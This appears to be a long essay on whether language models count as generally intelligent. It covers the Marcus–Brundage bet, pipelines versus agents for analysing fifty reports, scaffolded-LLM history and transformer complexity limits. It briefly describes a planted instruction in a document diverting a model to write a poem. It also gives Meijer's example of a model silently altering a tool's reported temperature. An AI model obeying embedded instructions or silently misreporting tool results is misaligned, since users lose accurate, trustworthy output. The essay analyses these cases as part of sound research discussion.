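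Psychologists distinguish a missing competence from a hidden one by removing whatever might be hiding it. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or just that they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them objects that seemed to float, the babies stared longer than at supported objects, so they did expect things to fall. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that his vocal tract hadn't been the main problem.

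Firestone describes similar experiments with image-recognition networks. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a network call a cat a dog. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues added a model of the human retina to their networks, so that a change had to survive blurring to fool them. The changes that still fooled the networks looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the pictures briefly also tended to answer "dog". In another case, networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels called meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". People restricted to a few of the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance.

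Networks seemed to differ much more deeply from people in judging whether two shapes were the same. People find this trivial, but when researchers trained nine networks to do it, all nine did little better than guessing.

Firestone asks whether machines process images as people do, and explicitly leaves aside whether they are intelligent. But his method also applies to the critics' second premise. The models' failure on the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi shows little, because the list of moves was too long for a reply, but that limit can't explain their trouble at eight disks. Their failure to reverse facts about invented celebrities may well reflect missing competence, since repeated attempts didn't help.

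Defenders of the models can abuse the distinction by blaming every failure on some hidden obstacle. They should have to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds. Any help they give the model must not contain the solution. Claude Opus 4.6 mastered an ARC-AGI-3 game with a strategy that people had supplied, so those people deserve part of the credit.

### From superhuman mathematics to general intelligence

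The opposite inference is that a model must be generally intelligent if it does something that only the most intelligent people could do, or that nobody has done. Meta's Alexandr Wang came close to this after the Riemann proof. He argued that the proof showed AI had exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He granted that models still needed knowledge, context and know-how in those fields, but said "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

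The difficulty of a task for people doesn't tell us how much general intelligence a machine needs for it, as Chollet argued about chess skill. Alexander recalls Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that a program able to beat a grandmaster could also decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. IBM then built Deep Blue, which could beat a grandmaster but couldn't play checkers.

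In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory. He points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, which many people had spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing like it, and answers there are much harder to check.

He is right about the inference, but the comparison understates the model's breadth. Deep Blue only played chess, while Claude models also write programs, summarise contracts and answer questions about history. Those other tasks are the evidence of Claude's breadth, and they already were before the proof existed.

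Marcus also argues that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. This is the critics' inference again, with "prove the Riemann hypothesis without help" as X, which almost no human could do either. Wang's concession about know-how is a better reason for doubt, because a general intelligence should be able to pick up the know-how of an unfamiliar field.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, drew a narrower conclusion. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI. He and Marcus agree that checking was essential but disagree about how much it will let AI do. Programming fits Yudkowsky's expectation, as the title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*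 suggests ("SWE" is software engineering), but negotiations and biographies can't be checked the way a proof can.

### Learning to drive in 20 hours

When Musk inferred superintelligence from the Riemann proof in November 2026, Yann LeCun replied that cars still can't match what most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of driving, even though the companies have billions of hours of training data. According to NDTV, he added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, and said, "And let's not talk about cats". He had been saying this for years, so he didn't invent the standard in response to the proof. In October 2024, Mint's *This AI pioneer thinks today’s AI is dumber than a cat* reported his view that AI models were far from matching the intelligence of our pets.

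The reply that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training is fair, for the reasons raised in the debate about how much data a learner needs. Another user of X told LeCun that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers and that the label "level 5" was irrelevant, but NDTV quotes no figures in support. The engineering standard for level 5 requires a car to be able to drive anywhere an ordinarily skilled person could, so a taxi service confined to certain cities doesn't meet it, however safe the service is.

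A third user said that LeCun sounded like they had in 2024, when they mocked ChatGPT for failing to count the r's in "strawberry". That failure had a fairly superficial cause, since a model receives the word as tokens and not as separate letters. The limits of self-driving cars would be comparable only if their cause were equally superficial.

Self-driving cars don't run on Claude, which all these replies leave out. We therefore learn little from the cars' failures about what Claude could learn, and a perfect robot taxi wouldn't make Claude more general. LeCun's examples count against Musk because superintelligence is supposed to mean outperforming people in virtually every field. For them to count against a language model, someone would have to give the model 20 hours in a driving simulator and compare it with teenagers who had never driven.

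EBR-bench, which measures whether an AI system gets better at a complex board game by playing it, comes somewhat closer to such a test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience. This result supports LeCun's point about learning with evidence that doesn't involve driving or robotics, but it predates Astra.

### Marcus's lists of errors

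In January 2020 Marcus concluded from GPT-2's mistakes that it was time to invest in different approaches. But GPT-3 solved most of a list of problems that GPT-2 had failed, and GPT-4 solved most of a list that GPT-3 had failed. In 2022 Alexander cited GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 to predict that updates would quickly fix many flaws in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Benjamin Todd later added GPT-4's results in a LessWrong post about the lists.

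Marcus conceded to Alexander that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly. But he saw no reason to think they had fixed the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that he and Ernie Davis could find lots of failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find plenty.

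The bet wouldn't have settled much. If a model gets 98% of such questions right, two people who try 500 in a day can expect to find ten failures, enough for a blog post that makes the model look unreliable. To find out whether the problem is going away, you need the error rate on new questions, chosen without regard to which ones the model gets wrong.

The record of fixed errors, conversely, may overstate how much models have improved. Marcus picked those questions because a particular model had failed them, and because replies involve chance, the same model might have got some of them right on a second try. Still, luck is unlikely to explain why new models twice solved most of a list.

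Alexander argued mainly from size. GPT-2 had roughly a billion adjustable numbers and GPT-3 roughly 100 billion, while the brain has perhaps 100 trillion, an estimate he calls irresponsible. Since the larger model reasoned better, he found it strange to conclude that nothing of this kind could ever match a brain, though he was close to 50–50 on the question. His argument shows that Marcus hadn't ruled out success by scaling, which is all Alexander needed, but it leaves open whether size alone would have been enough. Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning.

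They also disagreed about what a world model is. Marcus treats it as a distinct ability that the networks lack. Alexander thinks that brains build it gradually out of pattern prediction, and that people lose it in dreams or when they aren't concentrating. The experiments on Othello and taxi routes fit Alexander's view a little better, since the networks had maps of varying quality, but the unreliability of such maps is much of what worries Marcus.

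### Moved goalposts and advance predictions

Defenders of the models often accuse critics of replacing each test as soon as a model passes it. Replacing a test is sometimes reasonable. People once expected chess to require general intelligence, but it would have been silly to call Deep Blue generally intelligent for that reason. But if a critic discards every test that a model passes, no result could change his mind. Alexander noticed that even after AI systems could switch between chess and poetry, this still seemed like "a clever parlor trick".

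Optimists also change the definition of AGI, usually by making it easier to meet. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that when Jensen Huang said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia.

Predictions made in advance are harder to adjust. Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus bet against him in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Musk's forecast as a miss. Sceptics have also been badly wrong. Zvi notes that 35 days before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao said the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond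 current AI" and suggested 2050 as a date. The mathematician Daniel Litt lost an even-odds bet that there would be no proof by the end of 2026. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he had conceded another bet a few months earlier, on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal.

To make his view testable, Marcus would have to name a class of problems on which the present kind of model will keep making frequent errors, however much developers improve it. He would also have to say beforehand what counts as the present kind. He calls Lean a symbolic AI system, so he could count any success by Claude with Lean as a success for the hybrid designs he favours, while someone else could say that Claude used Lean much as a person uses a calculator.

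He has made one prediction of roughly the right sort. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields. That prediction will be wrong if models improve just as fast at work that nobody can check automatically.

Alexander gave a 66% probability that, before 2030, a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and he suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible standard. He was 90% confident that the first system most people accept as AGI would be developed from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, but only 40% confident that it would need no further major change in design. If models in 2030 still do worse than ten-year-olds on fresh questions, that will count against his view.

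### The bet of ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a more careful bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Four are supposed to be within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert and four would stretch the most capable people alive. In the order of their list:

| | Task | Intended level |
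|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately without spoilers | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read new novels and answer questions about them that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
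| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or with a non-expert user | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Top human |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Top human |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Top human |
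| 10 | Turn written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Top human |

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On those odds alone, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above $20/22$, or about 91%. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so in effect the result decides who chooses where all $22,000 goes.

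The AI can't be ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. A panel of judges whom both Marcus and Brundage accept will decide, with broad discretion. The judges should ask whether a task is feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so AI doesn't lose a point just because nobody tried. After Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they narrowed it. The AI now has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, and the papers should rely almost entirely on mathematics already in formal libraries.

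At the end of June 2026, the bet's page listed no ruling. Later results are relevant to several tasks but don't settle them. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 make the video-game task look much more achievable than EBR-bench did, although the ARC-AGI-3 games are small. Redwood Research's finding is encouraging for the programming task, but the bet requires reliably bug-free code even when the user can't program. The Riemann proof shows great skill with formal mathematics, but Alpöge and Claude didn't convert 20 existing papers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so the proof also doesn't clearly meet the condition of little or no human involvement.

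The evidence on the creative tasks is only indirect. *hurtling through 2026* describes a forecaster's high target for AI that year: an excellent ten-hour text adventure game, or an excellent visual novel, from a one-paragraph prompt. AI hadn't met the target at the mid-year check, though the judges were two AI models.

A reader complained under the original announcement that several of the tasks verge on superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because hardly anyone has written a Pulitzer-calibre book, and nobody is known for doing that and also making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Even the "ordinary adult" group includes writing obituaries good enough for the New York Times, which most adults couldn't do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this kind of mistake "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for scoring a machine or an animal against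 an inflated idea of what humans can do.

The threshold of eight makes the problem worse, because an AI that did all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the last four. If the proof task is the easiest of those, the bet could depend on whether AI can also produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Early forecasts fit this reading. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, while related forecasts on the site gave AI a 99% chance of doing the novel task and a 90% chance of doing the proof task before 2030.

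Success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, as Marcus and Brundage agreed, but they don't claim that a general intelligence has to pass. A win for Marcus would show much less, because a system could do everything an ordinary adult can do at a desk and still fail. The judges could make the result more useful by publishing a separate verdict on each task, since the first six are much closer than the others to what people usually mean by general intelligence.

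## Pipelines, loops and agents

A system that wrote a Pulitzer-calibre biography for the Marcus–Brundage bet would probably need thousands of calls to a model to find letters, read them, draft chapters and check facts. The software around the model, or scaffold, can determine each call and its text by following a script that a designer wrote in advance, or it can leave those choices to the model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls the first kind of system a workflow, which is a pipeline, and the second an agent.

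### Who chooses the next step

| Arrangement | Who chooses the next step | What a later call receives |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain of thought | The model, within one call | There is no later call |
| Pipeline | The designer, in advance | The output of an earlier step |
| Loop of reasoning and action | The model | Everything so far, plus the latest result |
| Tree search | A search program, using the model's ratings | One promising partial solution |
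| Lead model with workers | The lead model | Workers get instructions; the lead gets their reports |
| Debate | The designer, who sets the number of rounds | The other models' answers |

A long chain of thought is one growing text that the model writes in a single call. The model can try an approach, find a mistake and try another, but no software checks or deletes a bad step before the model continues from it. In a chain of calls, a scaffold can do both between calls, and it can also add new information. Users often can't tell the difference, because a product may make a dozen calls before it shows a single reply.

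In the simplest pipeline, each call works on the output of the one before. Anthropic gives the example of writing an outline, checking that it meets certain criteria, and then writing the document from it. A pipeline can also branch. For example, one call might sort customers' messages into refund requests and technical questions, and the scaffold then sends each kind to a different prompt. The number of calls is often known in advance. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists nine arrangements, most of which use a fixed number of calls between one and four.

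The best-known loop comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. The model writes a thought and requests an action, and the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the text. For questions about Wikipedia there were three actions: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. To find out which of two magazines is older, a model might search for the first, read that it started in 1844, and then search for the second. If $c_t$ is the text so far and $a_t$ is a thought, then

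$$c_{t+1} = (c_t,\ a_t),$$

so a thought changes nothing except the text that the next step starts from. An action also brings back an observation from outside. The number of steps depends on what the model finds, which makes this an agent.

Tree search gives more of the control to an ordinary program. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used it for a game of making 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. GPT-4 proposed possible first steps, including 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. In further calls, it rated each resulting position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the best five and prompted GPT-4 for the next step from each, which could lead to 10 − 4 = 6 and then 6 × 4 = 24.

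"Tree of Thoughts" tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A program had GPT-4 propose and rate several options for each step, then continued from the best ones. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way, compared with 4% using a single chain of thought. About 60% of the single chains had already gone wrong at the first step, and GPT-4 rarely recovered. Models trained to reason can now backtrack within one call, so they probably gain much less from this kind of search.

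In a fourth arrangement, a lead model divides up the task, writes instructions for other models and combines their reports. Debate doesn't use a lead model. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model answer the same question, receive one another's answers and revise their own. If the copies don't receive one another's answers and a program only counts votes, they aren't a chain in the strict sense, because no call's output goes into another call.

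The categories overlap. As *Workflow vs. Agent* points out, many real systems leave some decisions to code and others to the model. Anthropic classifies a lead model with workers as a workflow, although the lead model chooses the subtasks.

### Fifty documents through a pipeline

Suppose a researcher has fifty reports on companies that tried a four-day working week, and she wants to know whether output fell. Each report is about 12,000 tokens, so together they come to about 600,000. Astra's context window could hold them all, so she could ask her question in one call.

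The answer might not be reliable, though. Models often do worse as their prompts get longer, even within the limit, a problem that *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) calls context rot. *Subagents*, by the programmer Willison, says that context windows generally top out at around a million tokens, but that tests often show better results below 200,000. *Recursive Language Models* reports that GPT-5 could find a single phrase in a very long text, but did worse at much shorter lengths when the answer depended on almost every line. The researcher's question is of this harder kind, because it depends on all fifty reports.

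A pipeline for her question might have four steps:

| Step | Calls | Each call receives | Each call returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | 50 | The question, one report and a form | A completed form of about 200 tokens: company, length of trial, change in output, how the company measured it, a supporting quotation |
| Compare | 1 | All fifty forms, about 10,000 tokens | The results grouped by type of measurement |
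| Answer | 1 | The question and the grouped results | A draft answer |
| Check | 1 | The draft and all fifty forms | Corrections |

The scaffold stores the forms in a file and passes them on. No call has to read much more than one report, and the fifty extraction calls can run at the same time. Between steps, a simple program can reject any form whose quotation doesn't appear in the report.

This design fails when information in one report depends on another. Suppose report 17 says that the company measured output as in its earlier study, report 31. The call that processes report 17 doesn't include report 31, so it leaves that part of the form blank. Also, if two reports describe the same trial, the comparison may count it twice.

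The form itself can cause a worse error. Suppose several companies hired extra staff for the trial, so that their total output held steady while output per person fell. If the form has no question about staff numbers, the final answer can be misleading even though every call followed its instructions. The checking step won't catch this because it uses only the forms. Some human checks would miss it too. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes systems in which a person inspects an intermediate result only when confidence in it is low, and these forms would look complete. The researcher can add a question to the form and run the pipeline again, but only after she discovers the problem herself.

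### The same documents through an agent

The agent's first call receives the question, the titles of the fifty reports and descriptions of its tools. The tools let the agent open a report, search all fifty for a phrase, save a note or give a final answer. The call returns a short thought and a request to open report 1. The scaffold adds the report to the text and makes the second call, and so on.

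When report 17 mentions the earlier study, the model can look for it and open report 31. If it finds that one company hired extra staff, it can search the other reports for hiring. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives this freedom as the reason for using agents, because nobody can predict all the steps of open-ended research.

The freedom is expensive, because each call takes in everything that came before. If the agent opens the reports one at a time and keeps their full text, its calls take in

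$$12{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 12{,}000 \times 1{,}275 = 15.3\text{ million tokens},$$

roughly 25 times as many as the pipeline. Providers can reuse some of the computation, so the bill needn't rise by as much.

The text also grows long enough to make models less reliable. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the text once it passes a certain length and then continues from the summary. Zhang and colleagues object that this assumes some early details can safely be forgotten. A remark about temporary staff in report 3 may look trivial when the model writes the summary but prove crucial when it reaches report 40. Saved notes help only if the model saved the right details. In Anthropic's system, the lead model saves its plan at the start because the scaffold cuts off its context at 200,000 tokens.

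An agent can also stop at the wrong time. This design doesn't guarantee that it will open all fifty reports, and it might answer after reading twenty that agree. Some early agents at Anthropic did the opposite and kept searching for sources that didn't exist. In the ReAct experiments, the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Designers therefore often limit the number of steps. The researcher could also add a fixed step, like those in the pipeline, by having the scaffold reject a final answer until the agent has opened every report.

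A lead model could instead give ten reports to each of five workers, which would each start with an empty context and return a summary. The lead's instructions then matter a great deal. When Anthropic's lead model told its workers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions of the system also created 50 workers for simple questions. The workers couldn't coordinate, and the lead couldn't redirect them before they finished. So if report 17 and report 31 went to different workers, this setup would have the same problem as the pipeline.

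Zhang and colleagues designed a system that combines the pipeline with the agent. The model designs a pipeline for the question at hand and can replace it when it has more information. The scaffold keeps the documents outside the context window and at first gives the main model little more than their length and a short extract. The model then writes a program that can call a model on any part of the text. For the fifty reports, it could read a few, write a loop that extracts the results from all of them, and later write a second loop that looks for staff numbers in each.

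With the system, GPT-5 correctly answered about 91% of questions about 1,000 documents, far too many to fit in its context window. But a model can overuse this freedom. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that letting the calls make further layers of calls led to redundant work and answers in the wrong format.

### The hope that chains would become AGI

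The idea that chaining could turn a language model into AGI became popular in spring 2023. On 30 March the software developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly called GPT-4 to pursue a goal and stored earlier results in a database. Meanwhile Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle, was trying to automate a whole company with GPT-4. A friend who saw his prototype called it "babyAGI", as Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). The friend was half joking, according to Fast Company. The version Nakajima released had only 105 lines of code.

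BabyAGI repeats a cycle of creating, carrying out and prioritising tasks, as Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* If the goal is to open a café, one call might list the tasks, another might do the first of them, such as listing the necessary permits, and a third might reorder the rest. A database stores each result with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the scaffold can find related results later. Nakajima set the cycle in advance, but the model generates the tasks, so BabyAGI is partly a pipeline and partly an agent. His original version could only write about a task, but other developers soon made versions that could act on the internet.

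Kahn wrote that BabyAGI was definitely not AGI. Fast Company also wrote that it wasn't generally intelligent, but that its architecture suggested a way to push language models toward something like AGI. This view applies the "early AGI" claim to the software around the model.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge compared a scaffolded model to a computer. The model corresponds to the processor, the context window to the working memory (RAM), and the database to the disk. Tools correspond to the drivers that let a computer control a screen or printer, and the scaffold's code corresponds to the program. Millidge counted about 100 tokens of output as one operation, which GPT-4 could perform about once a second. He compared its 8,000-token context window to the memory of a Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s. Astra's window is about 130 times as large.

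Millidge also described where the comparison fails. A model will attempt almost anything you can describe in words, whereas a processor has a fixed set of instructions. But the model is also less reliable, and may summarise a text well once and badly the next time. He thought that individual steps would have to become much more reliable before anyone could build complicated programs out of them.

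In theory, such a computer is fully general, because you can express the operations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in ordinary language. This kind of generality is much weaker than AGI. A laptop has it too, but can do your taxes only if somebody has written the program. Millidge's comparison therefore raises the question of who writes the program. The researcher writes it in the pipeline for the fifty reports, while the model writes much of it in Zhang and colleagues' system.

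Seth Herd, who had studied how the brain controls its own thinking for about 20 years, compared chains to a mind instead. He thought an LLM alone was like a person with excellent automatic language but no goals, memory of past events or ability to direct her thoughts. He proposed adding all three in the scaffold and called the result a language model cognitive architecture.

Executive function is psychologists' term for the ability to direct one's own thinking. In an ordinary chat, the user supplies it by setting the goal, judging the reply and deciding whether to try again. Herd wanted additional calls to the model to do this instead, and he expected the added abilities to strengthen one another. For example, if a system failed to order a hairbrush online, one call could work out what went wrong. If the order form was the problem, the scaffold could retrieve memories of similar websites.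 If the search found no hairbrushes, the scaffold could retrieve cases where a shop used another name for them.

Herd conceded that Auto-GPT had achieved little of practical value and got stuck in loops or sidetracked. He thought some remedies might be simple, such as a model call to check whether recent steps look repetitive. But he doubted that the additions he described would be enough to turn the models of 2023 into AI that could threaten humanity.

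In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Sumers, Yao and colleagues developed an academic version of the idea, which they said outlined a path towards "language-based general intelligence". They connected it to programs such as Soar, which dates from the 1980s. Soar keeps facts, past episodes and if–then rules in separate long-term memories, and repeatedly applies the rule that best fits its current situation. Such programs fell out of favour partly because people had to write so many of the rules. A language model learns from text how to continue from almost any situation, so it might replace those rules.

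Progress was slower than enthusiasts had expected. According to AISafety.info, some people thought better scaffolds would come almost trivially and might even produce AGI, which hasn't happened. Models are also now trained to do some of the work that Herd assigned to the scaffold. He wrote that an LLM alone couldn't stop to think about an important decision, but reasoning models now do something like this within a single call.

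### What makes a component narrow

Sceptics may reply that a chain is only a series of narrow components. A component is narrow if it can do only one kind of task, whatever input it receives. A program that finds dates in a text is narrow, and so is a chess engine that an agent uses as a tool.

The case of a language model with a narrow job is less clear. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) presents a system that assigns customs codes to goods in fixed stages, using the model only for small, well-defined subtasks. You can test whether a model in such a role is a narrow component by changing its input. In the call that fills in the form for report 17, the model can probably still fill in the form if the report is in Portuguese, or if it mentions output only in a quotation from a factory manager. If the report contains an instruction to ignore the form and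 write a poem, the model may write the poem. The model still has its other abilities, although the prompt gives it a narrow job.

Those abilities may still be useless to the rest of the chain. The model could have reported the extra staff, but the form had no place for them. The pipeline as a whole also fits Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's description of a narrow system, because its designer decided in advance what it would do. It can't answer a question about fifty court judgments until somebody rewrites the form, whereas the agent could start on them with the tools it already has. So a pipeline may be a narrow system made of general components, which is almost the reverse of the sceptics' description.

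A model can also be weaker than another without being narrower. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls that GPT-5's programs made. GPT-5-mini is less capable, but it can attempt a similar range of tasks.

One reader of Millidge's essay thought that even the name "scaffolded LLM" was misleading, because a chain is a program that happens to use a language model for some of its steps. A word processor similarly makes many system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. Nobody calls it a "scaffolded system call", because its program explains what it does as a whole.

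This is a good objection when applied to a pipeline. The researcher chose the steps and wrote the form, and calling the result "Astra" would hide her contribution. The objection is less convincing for an agent, whose program may be little more than a loop, which Anthropic says is typical. An agent's next step depends on the model's reply, whereas an operating system opens the file and the program determines what happens next. If the researcher replaced Astra with GPT-3.5, the pipeline would still make the same 53 calls, probably with worse results, but the agent might never get past its first few searches.

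## Whether a chain can have general abilities that its parts lack

People who doubt that a chain could be AGI often call it a pipeline of narrow components. As an argument, this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each component of a chain is narrow.
2. Joining narrow components adds no generality.
3. So a chain is not generally intelligent.

A language model in a chain is probably not a narrow component, because it keeps its other abilities when a prompt gives it a narrow job. Those abilities can interfere with that job. Meijer's *Virtual Machinations* describes a model that uses a tool to look up the temperature in Palo Alto. If the tool returns 10,000°F, the model silently changes the figure to 100°F, whereas a narrow component would have passed it on. Meijer's remedy is to hide the figure from the model and let it handle only a label, which in effect makes the component narrower.

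However, some chains consist mostly of narrow parts, and a sceptic could add that a single call to a model is too limited to count as general. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that joining narrow components adds no generality.

### Neurons, firms and calculators

A whole can have abilities that all of its parts lack. For example, a person can understand a joke even though none of the about 86 billion nerve cells in her brain can. Each cell receives signals from other cells and sends its own when those signals are strong enough.

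A firm can build an airliner, which no employee could do alone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect groups of AI agents to act together in much the same way. But a firm's employees already have general intelligence, so the example doesn't show that generality can come from parts that lack it.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many small processes that have no minds themselves. In his example of a child building a tower, one process starts the tower, another adds blocks and a third decides when to stop. Adding a block requires further processes that find a block, pick it up and put it down. Minsky thought that intelligence appears only when such processes are joined in very special ways. This is a theory about the mind, and nobody has built a general intelligence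 from it, but it correctly identifies the main difficulty as how to join the parts.

Suppose you connect three calculators in a row. The first doubles a number, the second adds 3 and the third squares the result, so together they compute $(2x+3)^2$. A thousand calculators in a row would compute a longer formula, but still only one fixed formula. In this case the sceptics are right that joining the parts adds no generality.

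Engineers build general-purpose computers from logic gates, which do even less than calculators, so the narrowness of calculators doesn't explain why a chain of them lacks general abilities. One kind of gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, is enough to make a whole processor and its memory. The gates are connected in loops, so the circuit can store a result and use it later to determine what happens next. You could connect calculators into a programmable computer too, if you added storage and a way to choose the next operation.

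A computer still needs somebody to write its programs. A brain changes its own connections as it learns, and a firm that moves into a new business can hire a chemist. A row of calculators can't reorganise itself, and neither can the pipeline for the fifty reports, which kept using the same form even though it had no question about staff numbers. It is therefore easier to defend the weaker premise that joining narrow components in a fixed order adds little generality. That counts against pipelines, but not against agents that choose their own steps or systems that write their own new pipelines.

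### What a model can compute in one pass

Computer scientists have proved some results about what chaining adds, starting with the smallest unit, the single pass that produces one token. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which send text through a fixed number of layers, each processing all positions at once. A longer text adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations that a pass can perform in sequence stays the same.

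*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys which problems idealised transformers can solve when they answer yes or no about an input of length $n$. If the numbers inside the model have a precision of about $\log n$ bits, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and gates that can take a majority vote, where the number of gates grows no faster than some power of $n$. If the precision stays fixed as the input grows, the limit is tighter, and one pass can't always tell whether most of the bits in its input are 1.

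The shell game is an example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC⁰. A ball is under one of five cups, and someone keeps swapping two cups. If the ball starts under cup 2 and the swaps are 2–4, 1–4, 3–5 and 1–3, it moves to cup 4, then to cup 1, stays there during the third swap and ends under cup 3. Most complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuits can track the ball through sequences of every length. If they are right, any transformer that answers in one pass will get some long sequences wrong, however well it is trained.

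Nobody has proved this belief. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC⁰ may still contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. The limit also doesn't determine how long a sequence must be before a given model fails. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results, and so on, takes only about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. A model with dozens of layers might be able to do this, so a real model that fails on 50 swaps probably fails because of its training.

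### What written steps add

A model that can write before it answers can record the ball's position after each swap: 4, 1, 1, 3. Each new entry depends only on the previous one and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such steps add in general. If a transformer can write $t(n)$ tokens before answering, then for $t(n)$ of at least $n$

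$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big).$$

The left side is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The middle is the set transformers can solve by writing that many tokens. The right side is the set a Turing machine can solve in roughly $t(n)^2$ steps, ignoring small factors. So each written token lets a transformer do at least as much as one step of a simple computer, though not enormously more.

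| Tokens written before the answer | What an idealised transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ (20 for a million-token input) | Little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | The shell game and every similar problem with a fixed number of states |
| About $n^2$ | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P, which computers can solve in a time that grows as a power of $n$ |
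| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

In the proofs, the text serves as a computer's memory. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To get the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to compute the machine's position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

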